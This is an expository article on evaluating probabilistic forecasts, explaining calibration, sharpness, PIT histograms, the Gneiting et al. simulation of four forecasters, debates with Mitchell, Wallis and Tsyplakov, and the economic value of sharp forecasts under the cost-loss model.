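# Sharpness as a complement to calibration in probabilistic forecasting

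## What are calibration and sharpness?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for an event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, or a whole distribution for an uncertain quantity, whereas a point forecast gives a single value. For example, the Bank of England forecasts probabilities for a range of inflation rates, and financial risk managers forecast a distribution for the future value of a portfolio. People judge such forecasts mainly by their calibration and sharpness. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probabilities and what then happens. Sharpness is how concentrated the stated probabilities are. A forecaster who is 90% sure that tomorrow's temperature will be between 18 and 22 °C is sharper than one who is 90% sure that it will be between 10 and 30 °C.

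### Predictive distributions, intervals and coverage

A predictive distribution, written F, is the probability distribution that a forecaster issues for one outcome. F(x) is the probability she gives to an outcome of x or less. Suppose her forecast for tomorrow's maximum temperature is a normal distribution centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Then F(20) is 0.5, F(22) is about 0.84, and the probability she gives to a maximum above 24 °C is about 2%.

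A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The central 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end of the distribution, which here gives 16.7 to 23.3 °C. The central 50% interval runs from 18.7 to 21.3 °C. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals over many forecasts. A forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the outcome about nine times in ten, so a single miss proves little. Gneiting and Raftery (2002) told weather forecasters in their talk *Assessing predictive distributions* that nobody can verify a single probabilistic forecast, and that the evaluator has to average over many.

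### The probability integral transform

Checking coverage at 90% doesn't show whether the 50% or 80% intervals are right. The probability integral transform (PIT) can be used to check all the intervals together. It is the value F(x) of the predictive distribution at the outcome x, which gives the outcome's position within the forecast on a scale from 0 to 1. *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, gives the example that an outcome at the median of the forecast has a PIT of 0.5 and one at the 90th percentile has a PIT of 0.9. For the temperature forecast above, a maximum of 20 °C has a PIT of 0.5 and a maximum of 22.6 °C has a PIT of 0.9.

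If the forecasts are right, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is because the PIT is at most 0.1 exactly when the outcome is at or below the forecast's 10th percentile, which happens 10% of the time under a correct forecast. The same holds for every other percentage. An evaluator therefore collects the PIT values from many forecasts, draws a histogram with 10 or 20 bars and checks whether it is flat. A flat histogram also means that the prediction intervals have the right coverage at every level, as Gneiting (2004) noted in *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables*. With 20 bars, the middle 10 hold the outcomes inside the 50% intervals, and the middle 18 hold those inside the 90% intervals.

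When the histogram is not flat, its shape suggests what is wrong with the forecast. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2018), in *Verification*, simulated 100,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compared them with several wrong forecasts. The table shows three of these alongside the correct forecast. The coverage figures in the last column follow from the normal distribution.

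| Forecast (mean, standard deviation) | Fault | Shape of PIT histogram | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | none | flat | 90% |
| 0.5, 1 | too high | slope, highest on the left | 86% |
| 0, 0.75 | too narrow | U | 78% |
| 0, 2 | too wide | hump | 99.9% |

A forecast that is too narrow produces a U because too many outcomes land in its tails, and one that is too wide produces a hump because too few do. The intervals in the last row contain nearly every outcome, but they are still miscalibrated. A forecaster who says 90% and is right 99.9% of the time has misstated her uncertainty, as has one who is right 78% of the time.

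Weather centres often have no formula for F. They run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions and treat this "ensemble" of forecasts as a sample from the distribution. The equivalent check is to rank the observed value among the ensemble members. With five members there are six possible ranks, and over many days each should come up equally often. The shapes of this rank histogram have the same meanings as before, and *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) still uses it to compare AI forecasts with physics-based ones.

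### Definitions of the two properties

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) give the standard definitions in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Calibration is the statistical consistency between the predictive distributions and the observations. It is a joint property of the two, so the forecasts alone don't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. In Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen's paraphrase, a forecast is calibrated if one cannot tell the observation apart from a random draw from the predictive distribution.

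"Statistical consistency" is a deliberately broad term, and statisticians have defined it precisely in several ways. One definition requires uniform PIT values. A stricter one, auto-calibration, requires that whenever the forecaster issues a given F, the outcomes follow F. For events, this means that those given probability p should occur with relative frequency p, a familiar rule that Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) used in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*. In conformal prediction, a family of methods for building prediction intervals, "calibration" has a narrower meaning, a guarantee about average coverage. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that this guarantee is not directly linked to calibration in the PIT sense.

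Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions, and it is a property of the forecasts only. If one forecaster's 90% interval for tomorrow's temperature is 6.6 °C wide and another's is 13 °C wide, the first is sharper, and we can tell this before we know tomorrow's temperature. The 2004 conference paper called a method sharp if its prediction intervals were on average shorter than those of a naive forecast based on past climate. The 2007 definition drops this comparison and makes sharpness a matter of degree.

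Sharpness does not depend on the outcome, so the temperature forecaster could halve her stated standard deviation from 2 to 1 °C and become twice as sharp without learning anything about the weather. Comparing her forecasts with the outcomes would soon reveal the miscalibration. If her errors still had a standard deviation of 2 °C, her new 90% intervals would contain the outcome only about 59% of the time, and her PIT histogram would become U-shaped.

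### Two rain forecasters

Consider a town where it rains on 30% of days. Forecaster A says "30%" every day. Forecaster B says "90%" on a quarter of days and "10%" on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Over 1,000 days, A says "30%" every day and it rains on 300 of them. B says "90%" on 250 days, of which 225 are rainy, and "10%" on 750 days, of which 75 are rainy.

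| Forecaster | Stated probability | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| B | 90% | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| B | 10% | 750 | 75 | 10% |

Both forecasters are calibrated. Rain is a yes-or-no event, so the check is to group the days by stated probability and count how often it rained in each group. B said 90% on 250 days, and 25 of them were dry, which is the 10% that calibration requires. If it had rained on all 250, B would have been too cautious, and so miscalibrated.

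Only B is sharp. A forecast for an event is concentrated when its probability is near 0 or 1. This is close to how meteorologists already used the word "sharpness". The online guide *Forecast verification* describes it as the tendency to predict extreme values, and adds that a forecast of the long-run average has none. Again, one can see the difference from the two lists of probabilities before any rain falls.

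B's probabilities average 30% over the 1,000 days, the same as A's, because probabilities that match the frequencies must average to the overall frequency of rain. Calibration therefore determines the average of a forecaster's probabilities but not how widely they vary around it. Morris DeGroot (1987) described the two extremes of that variation in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*. His "useless" forecaster always repeats the listener's initial probability, as A does, and his "perfect" forecaster says only 0 or 1 and is always correct. Both are well calibrated, and B falls between them. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the two extremes with a place where rainy and dry days strictly alternate. One forecaster says 100% and 0% in turn, the other says 50% every day, and a calibration test cannot distinguish them.

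### The ideal and the climatological forecaster

Gneiting and colleagues describe forecasting a quantity such as temperature or wind speed as a game. In each case, nature picks a true distribution G, the forecaster picks a forecast distribution F, and the outcome is drawn at random from G. G reflects at least as much information as the forecaster has. The ideal forecaster always issues F = G. She cannot foresee the outcome, so when G is wide, her forecast is too. Nobody observes G, so real evaluators have only the forecasts and the outcomes.

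The climatological forecaster issues the long-run distribution of outcomes as the forecast in every case. For the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) suggests a smoothed version of the city's past 4 July records. The forecaster issues the same distribution a year ahead as the evening before. This forecast is calibrated because outcomes over the years follow their long-run distribution, but it often lacks sharpness. Forecaster A is a climatological forecaster for rain.

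B is ideal if no information available on the day could improve on her 90% and 10% forecasts. But if a satellite picture would split her 10% days into some with almost no chance of rain and others with a fair chance, a forecaster who has the picture can be calibrated and sharper than B. For this reason, Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in their review *Probabilistic Forecasting*, state the aim of forecasting relative to the information available.

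### The recommendation and its origin

In their 2007 paper, Gneiting and colleagues recommend judging forecasters by "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". Calibration is a constraint, and sharpness ranks the forecasters who meet it. The forecaster who arbitrarily halves her standard deviation is not calibrated, so her extra sharpness does not count in her favour. A and B are both calibrated, and B ranks higher because B's forecasts are sharper. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that this rule leads to the ideal forecaster, but the conjecture turned out to need qualification.

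Before this, evaluators mainly checked that PIT values were uniform. A. P. Dawid proposed this use of the PIT in 1984, and the economists Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997) argued for it in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*. They proved that no ranking of two wrong forecasts suits every user, because different errors matter to different users. Someone who cares about the average outcome may prefer a forecast with the right centre and too much spread, while someone who cares about the size of swings may prefer one with the right spread and the wrong centre. The true distribution is best for every user with the same information. So they proposed testing whether forecasts are correct by checking whether the PIT values of one-step-ahead forecasts are uniform and independent of each other. They favoured histograms and correlation plots over formal tests, because a failed formal test doesn't show what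 is wrong with the forecasts.

They also noted that a correct forecast based on more information is at least as good for every user as a correct forecast based on less. The histogram cannot distinguish the two, because both produce uniform PIT values. The check for independence helps only in part, since it exposes a climatological forecaster when one day's weather resembles the next but not when the cases are unrelated. Many applied studies still relied on the histogram. Gneiting and colleagues list five comparisons from 2000 to 2004, in spatial prediction, macroeconomics and finance among other fields, that judged rival methods by their point forecasts and the uniformity of their PIT values. The same paper includes a simulation in which four forecasters of very different quality all produce nearly flat histograms.

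The alternative grew out of weather forecasting. Around 2002 a University of Washington project, with funding from the US Department of Defense, was looking for ways to assess and communicate the uncertainty in regional forecasts. The group had an ensemble of five model runs and several statistical methods for turning it into full predictive distributions, and it needed a way to compare the methods. In the 2002 talk Gneiting and Raftery already described the challenge as maximising sharpness while maintaining calibration. At the time they thought that scores, which are single numbers computed from a forecast and its outcome, could supplement separate diagrams of calibration and sharpness but could not combine the two properties. By 2007 the group was recommending certain scores because they address both properties at once.

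In a 2004 report, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery credited the principle to a 2003 paper they had written with Balabdaoui and Anton Westveld. Related ideas were older. Gneiting's 2004 talk quoted a request from a 1997 workshop at the European weather centre ECMWF that ensemble forecasts be both statistically consistent and more informative than climatology. The Washington group combined these two requirements into a single rule that ranks them, and provided tools for applying it. The journal paper, submitted in 2005, ends with a request that sharpness be assessed routinely in studies that rank forecasters.

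Forecast evaluators still cite the rule as their standard. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies it to both ordinary and extreme weather. The paper tests calibration separately from the overall scores because a forecaster can get a good score by making forecasts sharper but less calibrated.

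## Why is calibration alone not enough?

The two rain forecasters showed that a calibrated forecaster can know a lot about tomorrow or nothing at all. A second problem arises with forecasts of a whole distribution, because a flat PIT histogram only shows that they are right on average. A forecaster who is wrong every time can still produce a flat histogram if her errors cancel out. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated both problems in one simulation in their 2007 paper and used it to argue that evaluators should assess sharpness too.

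### Four forecasters with flat histograms

In each round of the simulation, nature draws a number μ from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1). In a weather forecast, μ would stand for everything that anyone could know today about the atmosphere, and the remaining variance of 1 for what nobody can predict. Gneiting and colleagues ran 10,000 independent rounds with four forecasters:

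- The ideal forecaster sees μ and issues N(μ, 1), the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues N(0, 2), the long-run distribution of outcomes. Its variance is 2 because the variance of μ adds to the unpredictable variance.
- The unfocused forecaster sees μ but tosses a coin to pick either μ + 1 or μ − 1. She then issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and a normal distribution with variance 1 around the value she picked.
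- Hamill's forecaster comes from an example that the meteorologist Thomas Hamill published in 2001. He has three students and gives the task to one of them at random each time. One student issues N(μ + ½, 1), which is too high, and another issues N(μ − ½, 1), which is too low. The remaining student issues N(μ, 1.69), which has the right centre but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster therefore issue a wrong distribution in every round, even though they know μ. Yet all four PIT histograms came out nearly flat. The table gives the coverage of the central intervals, their average width and two scores. The log score is a penalty that grows as the forecaster gives less probability density to what then happens. (A later section gives the formulas for it and for the CRPS.)

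| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% / 90% intervals | Width of 50% / 90% intervals | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% / 90.0% | 1.35 / 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% / 89.5% | 1.49 / 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% / 90.1% | 1.52 / 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 51.3% / 90.7% | 1.91 / 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Every coverage figure is within 1.3 percentage points of its nominal level, but the climatological forecaster's 90% intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's, and her CRPS is 39% higher. Both scores rank the forecasters in the same order as the average widths do. Gneiting and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasters are "caricatures", but note that climatological reference forecasts and biases that vary from case to case are common in practice.

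### How wrong forecasts produce a flat histogram

The climatological forecaster always predicts the long-run distribution, so her intervals have the right coverage on average but not for each value of μ. Her 90% interval always runs from −2.33 to 2.33. It contains the outcome 98% of the time when μ is 0, but only 80% of the time when μ is 1.5.

With Hamill's forecaster, three faults happen to almost cancel out. The students who are too high or too low each get 86% coverage from their 90% intervals, and the one who is too wide gets 97%, which averages to the 89.5% in the table. In the histogram, the opposite slopes from the two biased students add up to a shallow U, and the hump from the wide forecasts fills it in. The share of PIT values below a given level p still differs from p by up to 0.0032, but with 10,000 rounds the standard error of that share is as much as 0.005, so the difference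 is too small to see in the histogram.

The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel exactly. When the coin gives μ + 1, her mixture is centered at μ + ½, which is too high, so outcomes fall below her 90% interval 9% of the time and above it 1% of the time. When the coin gives μ − 1, these percentages are reversed. Over many rounds, 5% of outcomes fall below the interval and 5% above it.

The same thing happens at every level p. In rounds where the coin gave μ + 1, some outcome μ + x has a PIT of p. In the other rounds the forecast has the same shape but sits 1 lower, so the outcome with a PIT of p is μ + x − 1. The share of all rounds with a PIT of at most p is therefore the average of Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1), where Φ is the distribution function of N(0, 1). This average is also the probability that her mixture in the μ + 1 rounds gave to outcomes up to μ + x, which is p by definition.

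### Kinds of calibration

Gneiting and colleagues define three kinds of calibration, each comparing the forecasts F with the true distributions G over a long run of cases.

Probabilistic calibration in effect means that the PIT histogram is flat. It requires the average of G(F⁻¹(p)) to equal p for every p between 0 and 1, where G is the true distribution of the outcome and F⁻¹(p) is the forecast's p-quantile (F⁻¹(0.1) is its 10th percentile).

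Marginal calibration requires the average forecast to match the long-run distribution of outcomes, which means that the average of F(x) equals the average of G(x) for every value x. An evaluator can check this without knowing G by plotting the average of F(x) minus the observed share of outcomes up to x. Gneiting and colleagues call this a marginal calibration plot. In the simulation, the difference stays close to zero for the ideal and climatological forecasters but not for the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster, whose average forecasts are too spread out. For example, outcomes above 3 occur in 1.7% of rounds, but the unfocused forecaster gives them an average probability of 2.9% and Hamill's forecaster 2.6%.

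For a threshold x, F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome falls below x, and G⁻¹(F(x)) is the threshold to which the true distribution G gives that same probability. Exceedance calibration requires that G⁻¹(F(x)) equal x on average. The average is x/√2 for the climatological forecaster and 12x/13 for Hamill's forecaster, so both fail. The condition is of theoretical interest only, because nobody observes G, and Gneiting and colleagues found no obvious version that uses observed outcomes instead.

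None of these three conditions implies another. A forecaster who reverses the sign of the mean and always issues N(−μ, 1) is marginally calibrated and exceedance calibrated, even though she predicts high values when low ones are likely. Her 90% intervals contain the outcome only 54% of the time. A marginal calibration plot can therefore supplement the PIT histogram but not replace it.

The economist Alexander Tsyplakov named auto-calibration in a 2011 reply, *Evaluating density forecasts: a comment*. A forecast F is auto-calibrated if F(x) = G(x | F), where G(x | F) is the distribution of the outcome given the forecast. Tsyplakov (2013) explains in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts* that an auto-calibrated forecaster is always both probabilistically and marginally calibrated. However, a forecaster can have both properties without being auto-calibrated.

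*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) gives an example simple enough to check by hand. The outcome is 0, 1 or 2, and the forecaster issues one of two forecasts, each half of the time.

| Forecast probabilities of 0, 1, 2 | True probabilities of 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 |

With outcomes like these, the PIT is a random draw from the range of probability that the forecast gives to the outcome. An outcome of 0 therefore always has a PIT between 0 and 0.5. A 0 occurs in 3/4 of the cases with one forecast and 1/4 of the cases with the other, so half of all PIT values fall in that range, as they should. The upper half of the histogram balances in the same way, so the histogram is flat even though both forecasts are wrong.

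Gneiting and Ranjan proved that probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent for yes-or-no events, so grouping days by the stated chance of rain fully checked the calibration of forecasters A and B. For quantities such as temperature, a forecast can be probabilistically calibrated without being auto-calibrated. The four forecasters in the simulation performed as follows.

| Forecaster | Probabilistic | Marginal | Exceedance | Auto-calibrated |
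|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Unfocused | yes | no | no | no |
| Hamill's | nearly | no | no | no |

### Miscalibration and missing information

The table separates two kinds of failure that the 2007 simulation presents together. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster are miscalibrated, and a stricter test would show this. The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated, and its only shortcoming is a lack of information.

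An evaluator can expose the errors of Hamill's forecaster just by sorting his forecasts by their stated variance. The 90% intervals contain the outcome 86% of the time when the variance is 1, and 97% of the time when it is 1.69. Sorting also exposes the errors of the unfocused forecaster, for example in the rounds where her mixture has components centered at 1 and 2. In these rounds, either μ was 1 and the coin placed the other component above it, or μ was 2 and the coin placed the other component below it. She gives the two components equal weight, but a μ near 1 is about 4.5 times as common as a μ near 2. The outcomes therefore average about 1.18, while her forecast has a mean of 1.5.

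Sorting the cases by forecast leaves the climatological forecaster's calibration unchanged, because she always issues the same forecast and the outcomes follow it. Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast ideal relative to a set of information if it is the true distribution of the outcome given that information. The climatological forecast is ideal relative to an empty set of information, but the unfocused forecast is not ideal relative to any set.

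An evaluator can detect the climatological forecaster's flaw only with the help of someone who knows more. Strähl and Ziegel (2015) do this in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* by checking whether one forecaster's PIT values are still uniform given what the others predict. They split the simulated rounds into four equal groups by μ and draw a PIT histogram for each. The climatological forecaster's histograms are far from flat. In the quarter of rounds with the highest μ, for instance, the outcome lies above her median 87.5% of the time. The unfocused forecaster's histograms remain flat because the coin toss still averages out within each group, and she fails only when the evaluator sorts the rounds by her own forecasts.

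Gneiting and colleagues take the position of a user who has to choose between competing forecasters. That user cares about the absolute quality of the forecasts, and a vague forecast is no more useful because the forecaster had little information. The climatological forecaster can be defended on the grounds that she made the best use of what she had. But she has the worst scores of all, even though she is the only one of the three inferior forecasters who is auto-calibrated.

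If evaluators could always test for auto-calibration, they would need sharpness only to compare forecasters who differ in information. But the test is difficult for continuous quantities, because a forecaster rarely issues the same distribution twice. According to Strähl and Ziegel, Gneiting and Ranjan thought such tests were unlikely to be feasible outside special cases such as yes-or-no events. Strähl and Ziegel disagree and propose their own tests.

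Strähl and Ziegel also show that an earlier test of this type needs a lot of data. In that test, two forecasters each choose one of five probability ranges for each yes-or-no event. To pass, a forecaster needs the observed frequency to lie inside her range for all 25 combinations of their choices. Strähl and Ziegel simulated a forecaster who always chose the range containing the true probability. She passed in only 11% of runs with 10,000 events and 85% of runs with a million. Evaluators with a few hundred forecasts mostly have to rely on weaker checks, so they need another way to notice a forecaster whose errors cancel.

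### The objection from time-series forecasting

The economists James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis rejected the argument from the simulation. In a 2008 working paper, they wrote that the example has features that are unrealistic for time-series forecasting and concluded that there is "no need for a subsidiary criterion of sharpness". The published version, Mitchell and Wallis (2011), *Evaluating density forecasts*, makes the same criticism, but its abstract no longer includes that conclusion.

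The example is unrealistic because nature draws a new μ in every round, without regard to earlier rounds. Inflation, output and share-price volatility depend on their own past, and an economic forecaster gets much of her information from that past. If she ignores some of it, her errors will tend to follow a pattern. For example, a climatological forecaster of inflation would have a run of high PIT values in a period of high inflation. Mitchell and Wallis therefore require more than a flat PIT histogram. They call forecasts completely calibrated if the PIT values are both uniform and independent, the two conditions that Diebold and colleagues had proposed for one-step-ahead forecasts.

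*Combining forecasts* (Wallis, 2011) describes a series in which each value is φ₁ times the previous value, plus φ₂ times the one before that, plus a random error from N(0, 1). The ideal forecaster uses both past values and has a forecast variance of 1. One rival uses only the previous value, and another uses only the one before it, as if her data arrived a period late. Each rival issues the correct distribution given the single value it uses, so both have flat PIT histograms.

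Wallis simulated 500 series of 150 observations for each of four pairs of φ₁ and φ₂, and applied a test by Jeremy Berkowitz. The test converts each PIT value into z = Φ⁻¹(PIT). If the PIT values are uniform and independent, the z values are independent draws from N(0, 1). The test checks jointly whether they have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between consecutive values. At the 5% level Wallis used, it should reject a correct forecast about 5% of the time.

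| φ₁, φ₂ | Value used by the forecaster | Forecast variance | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, −0.6 | last | 1.56 | 100% |
| 1.5, −0.6 | one before | 4.52 | 100% |
| 0.15, 0.2 | last | 1.04 | 17% |
| 0.15, 0.2 | one before | 1.02 | 30% |
| 0, 0.95 | last | 10.26 | 99% |
| 0, 0.95 | one before | 1.00 (ideal) | 5.6% |
| −0.5, 0.3 | last | 1.10 | 62% |
| −0.5, 0.3 | one before | 1.27 | 97% |

These results support Mitchell and Wallis. With φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 0.95, the last value does not help predict the next one, so the forecaster who uses it is in effect the climatological forecaster. With 150 observations, the test rejected her forecasts in 99% of the simulations. The rejection rate was low only with φ₁ = 0.15 and φ₂ = 0.2, where the forecast variances are 1.04 and 1.02, so there is hardly any sharpness to gain.

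Mitchell and Wallis also recommend comparing forecasts by a test based on the difference in their average log scores. Wallis applied it to the same forecasts and got much the same result. This does not show that evaluators can ignore sharpness, because a log score depends on how concentrated a forecast is as well as on its calibration. Choosing between two forecasters by log score therefore already rewards sharpness. The objection is to adding a separate sharpness criterion because the other checks supposedly fail.

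Econometricians still commonly test uniformity and independence together. Dovern and Manner (2020) list four papers from 2001 to 2019 that do so. They also consider it very likely that forecasting models in most fields of economics and finance misrepresent how a series depends on its past, a fault that produces dependent PIT values.

### When independent PIT values are not enough

Tsyplakov replied that Mitchell and Wallis had defined calibration too narrowly. He argued that calibration concerns the information a forecast is based on, and that a series' own history is only one kind of information.

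He agrees that their condition works when a forecaster predicts one step ahead using only the past of the same series. An evaluator who has the forecasts can then compute each past outcome from its PIT value and each PIT value from its outcome, so the past PIT values contain the same information as the past outcomes. If today's PIT is uniform whatever the earlier PIT values were, it is therefore also uniform whatever the past outcomes were, so the forecast is the true distribution given the past.

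The argument doesn't hold in other settings. If a forecaster can also use a second series, such as oil prices when forecasting inflation, uniform and independent PIT values don't show that she has used it well. If she forecasts several steps ahead, even the ideal forecaster's PIT values are generally dependent, because successive forecasts cover overlapping periods and the same surprise affects several of them. Tsyplakov (2014) notes in *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner* that independence may be irrelevant if she works from preliminary data that a statistical office later revises. Gneiting and colleagues also allowed cases to be places or people as well as times. Rainfall forecasts for 500 scattered sites, for example, have no natural order in which to test whether one PIT value depends on the previous one.

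Even with a single series, the evaluator can fail to find a dependence that exists. Tsyplakov constructed a series to show this, which in the 2014 version works as follows:

1. Convert the last value into its percentile under N(0, 1), as a number between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply it by a large whole number K and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. Convert the result back into a value from N(0, 1), and multiply it by √(1 − λ), where λ is a small number.
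4. Add a random error from N(0, λ) to get the next value.

Every value of this series has the distribution N(0, 1), so a climatological forecaster who always issues N(0, 1) has a flat histogram. But anyone who knows the rule can predict the next value almost exactly. With K = 1,000, a percentile of 0.123456 (a last value of about −1.158) becomes 0.456, and a percentile of 0.123956 (a last value of about −1.155) becomes 0.956. With λ = 0.01, the next value will be close to −0.11 in the first case and close to 1.70 in the second.

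The dependence is so scrambled that the usual tests on PIT values would not find it when K is large. Yet the informed forecaster's 90% interval is only 0.33 wide, a tenth of the climatological forecaster's 3.29, and her log score is lower by 2.3. In the 2007 simulation, the log score gap between the ideal and the climatological forecaster was 0.34. Tsyplakov admits that the series is artificial and unlike real forecasting problems. The example shows that passing the tests is weak evidence that nothing is left to learn, but not how often forecasters overlook information in this way.

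The climatological forecaster's PIT values in this example are dependent, but the available tests fail to detect it. In a variation in the 2014 paper, even a perfect test of complete calibration would not be enough. A forecaster knows the centre and variance λ of the true distribution, but adds random noise with variance β to the centre and widens her forecast to variance λ + β to allow for it. Her PIT values are exactly uniform and independent, yet if β is much larger than λ, her forecasts are far worse than the ideal ones. A marginal calibration plot could still reveal the problem, because her forecasts have an average distribution with variance 1 + 2β, while the outcomes have variance 1.

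Another, less contrived simulation by Tsyplakov has an outcome with a centre X and a spread that depends on a second variable Z. The evaluator can see X but not Z. The forecaster averages two forecasts, one based on X and the other on Z, and then adjusts the result until its PIT values look right given X. With 200 observations, two tests based on PIT values rejected this forecast in 4% and 6% of 10,000 simulations, about as often as they would reject a perfect one. A third test compared the log scores the forecaster achieved with the scores she should have expected if her distributions were right. The expected score depends only on how concentrated each distribution is, so this test checks whether her sharpness was justified. It rejected the forecast in 62% of the simulations.

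Tsyplakov nevertheless agrees with Mitchell and Wallis on one point. He finds a separate sharpness criterion "somewhat excessive", because a proper scoring rule already combines sharpness with calibration. He also considers the rule of maximising sharpness subject to perfect auto-calibration difficult to apply, because such calibration is so hard to achieve. (He also proved a version of that rule, which a later section covers.) He prefers to compare average scores, which works whatever the cause of the miscalibration. This requires a competing forecast, so he advises evaluators to build the best forecast they can, or find another good one, and test the forecaster against it.

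## Why is a constant but calibrated uncertainty of little use?

A forecaster's uncertainty can be constant in two ways. She can issue the same distribution every time, like the climatological forecaster, who had the worst scores in the 2007 simulation. Or she can make a good central forecast that changes from day to day and attach the same error bar each time. Either forecaster can be calibrated, but the first gives users no reason to act differently from one day to the next, and the second doesn't show them on which days the central forecast deserves more trust.

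### The same forecast every day

Meteorologists often judge the worth of a forecast with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes it for users of forecasts from ECMWF. Bad weather causes a loss L to anyone who has not taken precautions. Precautions cost C and prevent the whole loss. If the probability of bad weather is q, a user pays C if she protects herself, and qL on average if she doesn't. She should therefore protect herself whenever q is greater than C/L, her cost-loss ratio. (The rule assumes calibrated probabilities. If they are not calibrated, someone has to correct them first.)

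Suppose protection costs half the loss it prevents, so that it is worth buying only when the chance of rain is above 50%. Rain forecaster A says "30%" every day, so A's user never protects herself and expects to pay 0.30 of the loss per day. B's user protects herself on the quarter of days when B says "90%", which costs 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. On the other days she accepts a 10% risk, which costs 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, for a total of 0.20. The table gives the expected cost per day, as a share of the loss, for other ratios of protection cost to loss.

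| Cost-loss ratio | User of A | User of B | User with perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 0.95 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.285 |

If protection costs only 5% of the loss, both users protect themselves every day, because even B never gives a probability below 10%. B's extra information is then worth nothing. A forecaster saves a user money only if her probabilities sometimes fall above the ratio of that user's protection cost to the loss and sometimes below it. B's probabilities do this for every ratio between 0.1 and 0.9. A always gives the same probability, 30%, so A's user makes the same decision every day and does no better than someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days.

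Richardson measures the value of forecasts as the saving they bring over that baseline, divided by the saving from perfect forecasts. B's value is 67% for a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 and peaks at 71% for a ratio of 0.3, because the peak always lies where the ratio equals the frequency of the event. For users spread evenly over all ratios from 0 to 1, B's forecasts bring 57% of the possible saving and A's bring none.

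Real users' ratios are not spread evenly. Richardson lists estimated ratios of 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Of these users, only the road gritters and some of the airlines would gain anything from B, and the gritters would save just 15%. People with such low ratios need a forecaster who can sometimes say "1%". They gain more from forecasts of rarer events. More than 20 mm of rain fell in a day in 2% of cases, and ECMWF's forecasts of this event five days ahead had a value of up to about 0.6, nearly all of it for users with low ratios.

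Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, uses resolution to explain why a constant forecast is useless. Resolution is how much knowing the forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution is auto-calibrated but has zero resolution.

### A good forecast with a fixed error bar

Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's minimum temperature as well as anyone can. Her errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 °C on calm days and 3 °C on volatile days. The two kinds of day are equally common and come in random order. She attaches the overall distribution of her past errors to every new forecast, without distinguishing between calm and volatile days.

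This distribution is an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) and is calibrated overall. Its 90% interval extends 3.85 °C on either side of the central forecast. A second forecaster makes the same central forecasts but issues N(0, 1) for the error on calm days and N(0, 9) on volatile days.

| | Constant error bar | Varying error bar |
|---|---|---|
| Width of 90% interval, calm days | 7.69 °C | 3.29 °C |
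| Width of 90% interval, volatile days | 7.69 °C | 9.87 °C |
| Average width | 7.69 °C | 6.58 °C |
| Coverage, calm days | 99.99% | 90% |
| Coverage, volatile days | 80% | 90% |
| Average coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Expected CRPS | 1.195 °C | 1.128 °C |

The constant interval is more than twice as wide as it needs to be on calm days and too narrow on volatile ones. It misses the outcome on about 100 of 1,000 days, nearly all of them volatile.

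A fruit grower loses her crop if the temperature falls below 0 °C. On days when the central forecast is 3 °C, the probability of frost is 0.13% if the day is calm and 15.9% if it is volatile, but the forecaster with the constant error bar always gives the average, 8%. If the grower follows the cost-loss rule and her cost-loss ratio is 0.05, she protects her trees on all of these days and pays 0.05 of the loss per day. With the varying error bar, she protects them only on volatile days and pays an average of 0.026 of the loss per day, about half as much.

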